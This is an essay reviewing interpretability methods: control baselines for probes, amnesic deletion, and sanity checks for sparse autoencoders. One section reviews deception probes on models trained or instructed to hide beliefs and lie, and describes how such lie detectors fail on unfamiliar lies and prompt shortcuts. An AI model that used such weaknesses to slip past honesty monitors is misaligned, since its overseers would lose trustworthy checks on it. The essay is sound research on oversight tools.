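To test a claim that activations form groups, a researcher can also run the mapping program on artificial points with the same average, variances and correlations as the real activations, and see whether clusters appear. A round cloud of noise would be too weak a comparison, since real activations vary much more in some directions than in others and would look different from it even if they formed no groups. The same test would suit Goodfire's map of bacterial species in Evo 2, but the artificial species should also inherit their values along the branches of the real evolutionary tree, because species are not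 independent observations.

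## Does a probe find anything the model itself computed?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from another model's activations. They can measure how well it predicts that property, whereas they have to spot patterns in a plot of activations by eye. For a linear probe with K possible labels, they collect the activation h for each of several thousand labelled inputs and compute K scores, Ah + b. The matrix A holds a direction for each label, and the vector b holds an offset for each. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If a word scores 2 for noun, 1 for verb and 0 for adjective, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct labels more probable and does not change the model being studied.

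High accuracy on new inputs supports readability, the claim that a simple decoder can recover the property. But a probe can reach high accuracy for three reasons. The property may be easy to identify from the input, as the part of speech of "the" is from the word itself, so a probe could recover it from any system that preserves the words. The probe may have enough parameters to learn the task by itself. Or the model may have computed the property. Researchers have developed a separate control for each possibility.

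### Random labels and the probe's own capacity

To measure what a probe can learn by itself, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it labels that no model could have computed. They assigned each distinct English word a random part of speech out of 45 and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might be an adverb wherever it occurred. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They defined

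selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so the extra capacity improved memorising by 21.6 points and the real task by only 0.1. With the hidden layer cut to ten units, the probe still scored 97.2 on real parts of speech, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

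Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word's identity easier to read. If so, the random-label score depends on the activations as well as the probe, and subtracting it does not isolate the probe's capacity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) had this problem with a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. It was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the random-label task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has a single label in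 the task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

Researchers now design the random labels to test for specific shortcuts a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a given hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, so they detect something besides position. Their average margin in AUROC was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

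### What an untrained network already provides

Researchers test whether the model contributed anything by running the same probe on copies of the network with random weights, since random labels cannot show this. The appendix of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes three such experiments, each with 100 random copies.

The first used probes on every layer of BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews, with 1,000 sentences and the average activation over each. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were never statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. At the usual 0.05 significance level, this means that at every layer, probes on at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the probe on trained BERT.

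Random networks can do this because a review's words indicate its sentiment. Suppose a network assigns each word a random vector, and a researcher averages the vectors over a review. The average is h = Ef, where the columns of E are the word vectors and f lists each word's share of the review. A probe with direction w then computes w·h = (Eᵀw)·f, which is a weighted count of words. A count that gives "superb" a positive weight and "awful" a negative one will classify many reviews correctly, and random layers on top distort the count but don't destroy it.

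This result shows that we can't conclude BERT has computed the sentiment just because a probe beats guessing. BERT's activations still carry information about sentiment, since the probes can predict it from them. Its later layers may also compute it, because the trained model's advantage over the random copies grew towards the last layers, and a test on 1,000 sentences can miss a small advantage.

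The second experiment probed for parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers scored clearly higher than the random copies, and by a much smaller margin than they had over guessing. The other layers may still hold plenty of information about parts of speech, because the word embeddings supply much of it and it survives random layers. A good score at those layers therefore doesn't show an effect of BERT's training.

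The appendix mentions no correction for testing 12 layers, and with only 100 random copies, no layer could pass the test with one. This doesn't affect the sentiment result, since a correction could only make the test harder to pass, but it leaves the part-of-speech result for the middle layers unproven by the corrected standard.

In the third experiment, Pythia-160m, a small language model, processed the names of places, and probes predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the model's activations. The probes were scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that their predictions account for, so always guessing the average scores 0. Here the null networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the blocks above them. The embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, and random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained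 model's last layers beat the random ones by about 25 standard deviations, which is too large a gap to plausibly be chance, however many layers are tested.

So the trained blocks make place more readable than random blocks would. The paper also concludes that the model encodes space "beyond the geometry inherent in the embeddings". To support that, the trained layers have to beat the embeddings' score of 0.45. Beating random blocks isn't enough, because random blocks damage the information they receive. If their scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, a trained last layer scoring 0.43 would beat them by 25 standard deviations, even though place would be less readable from that layer than from the embeddings.

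More recent work uses the untrained network as a baseline. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on tasks that compare two numbers scored 0.86 to 0.89 before the model was trained. Each test pair was new, but its individual numbers had appeared in other pairs, so the probe could learn a value for each number. The paper therefore does not treat those scores as evidence that the model encodes the comparison. Shuffled labels would not have exposed the problem, since probes trained on them scored below 0.56 on the same tasks. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also ran its search for readable features on untrained copies of three models. The search scored 0.60 to 0.68 on those copies and 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained models.

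### How much do word associations explain?

A trained network can beat a random one without building anything like a map, because it also learns which words go together. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this by replacing the network with static word vectors, which record which words tend to appear near each other and are the same in every sentence. On 39,585 places, averages of these vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Llama-2-7B reached about 0.88, but its input embeddings did no better than the static vectors. Some of the associations are easy to recognise, such as eastern places having vectors closer to British spellings like "organising" and western places having vectors closer to the names of American universities.

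Most of Llama's advantage came from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average coordinates of the correct country would score 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35 for Llama and 0.06 for GloVe, one of the static vector sets. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average.

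If the activations held latitude and longitude along two fixed directions, a probe that had found those directions would still work on a new continent. The failure is therefore good evidence that these probes had not found a map, but weaker evidence that no map exists, because training may have favoured directions that identify countries. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which removes the ambiguity of names like "Paris". These reached 0.79, about the same as Pythia-2.8B. Llama still had a much lower median error, 758 km against 2,448 km, but richer word associations might explain that too.

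### Predicting features that mean nothing

A related method maps word embeddings onto feature norms, which are tables of the properties people associate with concepts (for example, that a raven is a bird). Researchers have often taken good predictions as a sign that the embeddings contain those properties. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) tested this inference by having the method predict false tables from BERT's input embeddings.

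| What the method had to predict | McRae norms (F1) | Buchanan norms (F1) | Binder norms (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Random features, same number per concept | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Differences in word length | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers throughout | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Real features, predicted from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

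F1 here combines the share of the top ten predictions that are correct with the share of the correct features that appear among them. Even the real features, used to predict themselves, scored only 0.27 on the McRae norms, so we can infer little about the embeddings from a low score on those norms.

The score for word length was 0.71, even though each "rating" was just the difference in letters between the concept's name and the feature's name. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute this to the many tied ranks. Another likely cause is that the features fall in a similar order for most concepts, because a five-letter feature name is closer in length to most short words than a twelve-letter one is. A method could then score well by giving the same order every time, without using the embedding. The real ratings may have the same weakness, and a baseline that always predicts the average ranking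 would show how much of the 0.74 depends on the embeddings.

The other results are less damaging than the paper suggests. Real features scored roughly two and a half to three times as high as random ones on the three norms. The group also replaced each concept's categories with random ones, so that a raven might become a fruit, and the score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. But most of each concept's features stayed the same, since the average concept has about 13 features and a raven, for example, has only three categories. Scoring the categories separately would have been a better test.

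*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026) comes from an overlapping team and reuses these results, so it is not independent evidence. The team writes that shuffled features scored nearly as high as real ones, but their own table contradicts this (0.10 against 0.25 on the McRae norms). In their new experiments on attention, the activation at a word's position looked less like the word's original embedding in deeper layers, and pictures of attention still looked linguistically plausible after the team shuffled the embeddings. A probe at the position of "dog" may therefore be reading information from other words. The identity of "dog" may still be present, though, because a linear probe can read a rotated copy of the embedding as easily as the original.

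### Does the model use what the probe reads?

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by deleting that information and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. The deletion method, INLP, trains a linear probe, removes from every activation the directions the probe reads, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until no probe beats guessing the most common label. One control deletes the same number of random directions. Another gives the model the true labels back to see whether performance recovers.

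Probes could tell where a phrase starts in BERT's input with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for guessing. But deleting that information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which rose slightly from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Deleting information about detailed parts of speech reduced that accuracy from 94 to 12 per cent, while random deletion reduced it to 56 per cent. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion reduced word prediction accuracy, though six is too few to establish much.

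The phrase result refutes the inference from readability to use, at least for BERT's final activations in this setting. However, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, so grammar was of little use. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start and end lowered accuracy by 0.82 and 1.52 points, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 for removing random directions. This is a small sign that BERT does use the information when the word is hidden.

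Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, based on the average activation for that label. LEACE provably removes all the information about the property that a linear probe could read. Before deletion, BERT's accuracy was 94.1 per cent.

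| Property | Method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after deletion | After deleting as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Broad parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
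| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties. Part of the reason is that BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so deleting 765 random directions leaves three dimensions and deleting 779 leaves none. INLP's own directions can overlap, so removing the same number of them may delete less. The newer methods give a much fairer comparison, and with them targeted deletion always did more damage. Returning the true labels then brought accuracy to about 97 per cent, which is good evidence that BERT uses these properties or something closely tied to them. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found 125 papers since 2024 that cite INLP without mentioning either newer method.

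Researchers can also delete the individual units that a probe ranks highest. In 2022, *Much Easier Said Than Done* reported that deleting highly selective units from image classifiers did little or no damage. In four networks, including AlexNet and ResNet101, a unit's selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. This makes sense because setting a unit to zero changes little if its output was already close to zero. The result refutes the claim that selectivity alone identifies the units a network relies on. Probes may still be a rough guide, since the units they select overlap with the ones that matter.

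### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

Some researchers hope to use probes to detect when a model is lying. Such a detector has to work on lies unlike its training examples, and tests in 2026 suggest that current ones often don't. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, the same probes scored an AUROC of about 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they labelled true statements false and false ones true. A probe that detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would make this mistake, because "Paris is not in France" still pairs them. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both forms.

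The labels can also be wrong, because a model trained to say something false is lying only if it believes otherwise. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and checked that the belief appeared in the models' written reasoning. They tested a probe design from Apollo Research and their own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activation where the model answers the question "Did you lie?" The Apollo design's median balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on lies that models were instructed to tell to 0.52 on lies instilled by training. The median for Did-You-Lie fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

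Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so some of the signal remained. Much of the loss must therefore come from the cut-off for calling something a lie, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary conversations. To separate the effect of the kind of lie from the effect of how the model acquired it, they also instructed ordinary models to keep the secret about the user's gender. The Apollo design was still close to guessing, so training alone cannot explain its failure. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training weakened it.

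Probes can also pick up whatever happens to accompany truth in their training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the choice of training prompt accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in deception probes' performance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for specific shortcuts by having Llama 3.3 70B play characters such as a flat-earther. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. At first, every lie followed a character prompt and every truth followed the ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When both answers followed the same character prompt, the AUROC of Did-You-Lie fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

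Another of the group's tests set truth against obedience. The model was told to give a sum in square brackets, and the test compared a wrong answer in square brackets with the right answer in round brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, meaning they tended to rate the obedient answer as the true one. The exception scored 0.956, but its ratings were badly reversed on other tests. A new probe, whose training data included true answers that broke instructions, scored 1.000 here and 0.976 on the shared character prompt. The perfect score was expected because the group designed the training data to remove this shortcut. Other shortcuts remain, since on Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie scored almost perfectly on all three of the group's shortcut tests but only 0.171 with the shared character prompt.

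In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, such as logical or fictional truth, worked well on the others. The same probes were close to guessing (about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to please the user or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes had missed it.

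They are right that a failed transfer does not rule out a general direction, but success after joint training is weak evidence that the model has a shared representation of truth. Suppose that truth moves activations along (1, 0) in one domain and along (0, 1) in another. A probe along (1, 1) reads both, even though the domains share no truth direction. Holding out one kind of lie and training on all the rest would be a better test. Their interventions also give little sign that the model uses the general direction. Pushing activations along directions specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse.

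## Do sparse autoencoders recover the features a model uses?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it can find features that researchers hadn't thought to look for. But without labels, researchers have no correct answers to check its results against, so they have tested SAEs indirectly, using artificial data with known features, partly random SAEs, networks with random weights and repeated training runs.

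### How a sparse autoencoder works

The case for SAEs rests on the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A 100-dimensional space can hold only 100 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold thousands that are nearly perpendicular, since the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.1 of zero. These small overlaps cause little interference if few features are active at once. Under this hypothesis, an activation x is a sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, where each f is the direction of a feature, each a is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero.

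An SAE tries to recover this sum from the activations alone. Its encoder computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary (a latent), z = σ(Wx + b), where σ sets low values to zero. Its decoder gives each latent a direction d and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstructed activation. The second is a penalty for using latents, weighted by λ. The original design, the ReLU SAE, uses this loss. Later designs mostly limit the number of active latents more directly. TopK keeps only the k strongest latents for each input, BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, and each dictionary has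 to reconstruct the activations by itself.

A low loss does not guarantee that the learned directions match the true ones. Suppose two features at right angles are always active together, each with strength 1. Two latents can reconstruct their sum perfectly, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing midway between them can too, with strength √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The dictionary that merges the two features therefore has the lower loss.

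### What the usual measures could refute

Researchers usually judge SAEs by four measures. Explained variance (R²) is the share of the variation in the original activations that the SAE's reconstruction reproduces. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can use another model's description of a latent to predict which texts activate it. Sparse probing trains a probe on only the one or few latents that best separate examples of a known concept. Causal editing copies the strengths of some latents from one input to another. If the latents for country are copied from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model's output should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

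A poor score on these measures can count against the claim that an SAE finds the model's features, but a good one supports the claim only if something that has not found them would score worse.

| Measure | Result that would count against the claim | Result that would make a good score worthless as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | The model's predictions get much worse when it runs on the rebuilt activations. | Random directions rebuild the activations equally well with as few active latents. |
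| Interpretability score | No description predicts when most latents respond (assuming that people could describe the model's features at all). | Latents from an untrained network score as high. |
| Sparse probing | The model uses a concept, but no small set of latents picks it out. | Latents with random directions or random responses pick it out equally well. |
| Causal editing | The edit leaves the intended answer unchanged, or changes unrelated answers too. | A partly random dictionary allows equally clean edits. |

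### Features hidden in artificial data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data built from features they had chosen. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them, with strengths near 1. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data's number of features and sparsity. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This is a strict standard, since the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.35.

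In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs each explained 67 per cent of the variance but recovered three of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. In the second version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others, to roughly imitate real activations. JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while TopK recovered 43 per cent of them.

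The 9 per cent figure that Korznikov and colleagues emphasise excludes their best design, TopK, and gives rare and common features equal weight. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Under the distribution used here, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 60 per cent of all the occasions on which a feature is active, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. Whether this is good enough depends on the purpose, since someone looking for a rare but dangerous feature would care about the half of the features that even TopK missed.

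Features in the test also interfered with each other more than those in the real dictionaries it was meant to represent. When 20 features are active in 100 dimensions, their overlaps add noise of about √(20/100) = 0.45 to the measurement of any other feature. If an encoder already had the true directions and took the dot product of each with the activation, the result would be above 1 for about 10 active features and about 40 inactive ones. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues later trained on a language model had 160 of 73,728 latents active in 2,304 dimensions. By the same calculation, the noise would be 0.26, and the result would be above 1 for about 80 active features and 5 inactive ones.

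Still, TopK's near-perfect result in the simpler version shows that the task was possible. Korznikov and colleagues prefer the explanation that training an SAE to reconstruct its input does not reward it for finding the true features. TopK's result weakens that explanation, because TopK was also trained to reduce reconstruction error. Korznikov and colleagues call its success an artefact of the artificial data, because partly random TopK SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones on real activations. But the measures used on real activations may be unable to detect the difference.

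*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a harder set of artificial data, with features that tend to occur together and features that can occur only when a broader "parent" feature does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a lower-bound test, because a design that fails on data built to satisfy the superposition hypothesis is unlikely to work on a real model. When Korznikov and colleagues tried their four designs on it, a TopK SAE with 20 active latents explained 89.7 per cent of the variance, and the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64. A BatchTopK SAE with 100 active latents explained 89.1 per cent, with an average cosine of 0.49. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct activations about equally well but differ substantially in how closely they match the true features.

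### Dictionaries that are partly random

No one has a list of the true features of a real language model, so in their second experiment Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three kinds that had to keep some of their parameters at or near their random starting values. The *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns. The *frozen encoder* keeps the random weights that determine what each latent responds to, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

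These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Sparse probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

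Korznikov and colleagues report in their summary that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and causal editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the sparse probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline came close to trained SAEs on every measure. The frozen decoder was far behind on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder was well behind on probing with five latents. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

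The baselines are also not fully random. The directions in the frozen decoder that scored 0.692 were sampled from a distribution with the same covariances as Gemma's activations, so they contained some information about the model. The baseline's encoder was trained without restriction, and the encoder determines when a latent activates. Sparse probing and the interpretability score both depend on when latents activate, so this baseline is a weak test of either metric.

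The soft-frozen decoder has even more freedom. If s is a latent's random start and u is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

v = 0.8s + 0.6u

This direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with the start and has a cosine of 0.6 with u. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, so 0.6 is about 30 times the typical value. If four latents with unrelated starts each have a cosine of 0.6 with the same feature, their random parts partly cancel when added, and the sum has a cosine of 0.83 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a true feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any random start is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. That is correct for single latents, but it does not show that the dictionary as a whole has learned nothing about the feature.

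They also tried tighter limits. When a latent must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its starting direction, it can still reach 0.31 with a chosen feature. Under this limit, explained variance fell to 0.691 and single-latent probing to 0.637, while causal editing fell only to 0.681. This is better evidence for their case than the original baseline, at least for causal editing. They also found that most directions in a JumpReLU SAE had barely moved from their starting points after 5 per cent of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. This supports their suggestion that SAEs may improve mostly through small adjustments to random directions, which they call lazy training.

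To compare the scores, we need to know what a useless method would score. In sparse probing, guessing scores 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues give the gap between the frozen decoder and the trained SAE as 4 per cent with one latent, but it is 13 per cent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The causal editing score averages how often the intended answer changes and how often other answers stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. On a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, so none of them worked and the tie is uninformative. One frozen decoder for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 in probing, yet it scored 0.485 in causal editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE.

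In tests on layers from three models, with three runs each, trained SAEs significantly outperformed the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 in single-latent probing and 20 of 30 in causal editing. Nearly a third of the probing and editing comparisons showed no significant difference (the paper reports roughly a quarter). With only three runs, a test can easily miss a real difference.

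So "match" is too strong, but the experiment still weakens the common argument that probing accuracy shows an SAE has learned features. A single latent in a frozen encoder, which responds to random patterns, can pick out a concept with 64 per cent accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to scale, since among tens of thousands of random latents a few will track almost any concept. If a trained SAE scores 72 per cent, only the margin above 64 per cent is evidence of learned features. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reading the gap separately for each measure. They do not present their results as a verdict on SAEs in general.

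### Are the measures too blunt?

A trained SAE and a partly random one may tie on a measure that cannot distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones, even if one is much better. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, can make this distinction. One check was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For single-latent probing, a difference between two scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035, so the gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is too small. For interpretability, the threshold is 0.016, so by this standard the trained SAE's lead of 0.02 to 0.03 is probably real, though small.

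Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data from *SynthSAEBench* and compared their test scores with how well they had recovered the true features. Sparse probing scores tracked recovery fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 for single features. But when the probes used 16 latents, nearly every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, while the average cosine between its latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores near the top of the 16-latent test would therefore provide very little evidence about which SAE is better.

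Two other SAEBench tests did much worse. Both remove the latents most associated with a concept. One then checks whether only the intended classifier gets worse, and the other checks whether a bias disappears. Chanin gave the bias test a perfect dictionary made from the true features, and the dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With some settings, scores on both tests also fell during training. Trying a measure on a case where the right answer is known is a good way to refute it, and developers could do this before anyone uses the measure to rank SAEs. A newer version of sparse probing uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect differences as small as 0.004 with one latent, so it would be a better test of the frozen baselines.

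### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, left the SAEs alone and randomised the language model. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
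- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding

The interpretability score was the AUROC of a language model that used a description of a latent to judge whether the right words were marked in a text. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smaller models. Explained variance and the similarity between original and reconstructed activations also distinguished the control from both versions much better than they distinguished the two versions from each other.

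Random networks can produce interpretable latents for the same reason they can support accurate probes. If word embeddings are already sums of a few features, multiplying them by a random matrix gives sums of the same features in new directions. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network made artificial data look slightly sparser, though they leave open which effect matters more. An SAE latent for the word "cat" in such a network is not an error, because the activations do contain information about that word.

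One measure did separate trained from randomised models. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activity over different tokens. A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of ln 8, or 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised models it stayed lower, so their latents mostly tracked one or a few tokens. But the noise control also had high entropy, so a latent is a good candidate for a learned feature only if it responds to many different tokens and someone can still predict when it will respond.

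Heap and colleagues allow that SAEs can find more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted far more structure from the trained networks. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers accepted the paper's results but thought the program for writing and scoring descriptions was partly responsible for them. This report is second-hand, and a later study of GPT-2 also obtained high interpretability scores from random weights.

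### Do the same latents come back?

If the features an SAE learns are really in the activations, a second SAE trained on the same activations should learn them too. Chanin cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30 per cent of latents recurred when the random seed changed. Researchers often count recurring latents with Hungarian matching, which pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one to maximize total cosine similarity.

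In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data and compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same reference latent, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Training tokens | Shared latents, BatchTopK | Shared latents, ReLU |
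|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The usual measures barely reflected this. When run on activations rebuilt by one ReLU SAE, the model kept 99.3% of its predictive performance after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. Weakly matched latents could also have unrelated meanings. For example, one that responded to medical words after 5 million tokens was paired with a reference latent for mathematical expressions and code.

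Two details make the percentages hard to interpret. First, Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps the same and used each activation only once, but these statements cannot both be true. With their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference. The smallest SAEs may therefore have been undertrained. Second, in two of the three matched pairs listed, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would almost never happen by chance. The SAEs therefore seem to have started from the same random weights, so some latents may match only because neither changed much during training.

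Similarity scores need a null model to show how much similarity would arise by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every score with the score for random dictionaries. When training was short, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between runs was within 1.5 per cent of the random level.

The best recent evidence for SAEs comes from a much larger test of this kind. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52 per cent of latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent or fewer.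 All the runs processed the same activations in the same order, so runs on different text might agree less.

This result is hard to reconcile with lazy training, at least for the stable half of the dictionary. If two latents from different runs had each kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their unrelated starting directions, and had leaned as far as possible towards the same feature, their cosine with each other would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. For a typical pair to reach 0.7, each latent must have moved far enough that its cosine with its starting direction was at most about 0.55. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders would almost completely fail this test, although they come close to trained SAEs on some of the usual measures.

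Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of cosine thresholds, even though many latents had high interpretability scores. Unlike the interpretability score, reproducibility could therefore distinguish the trained network from the random one.

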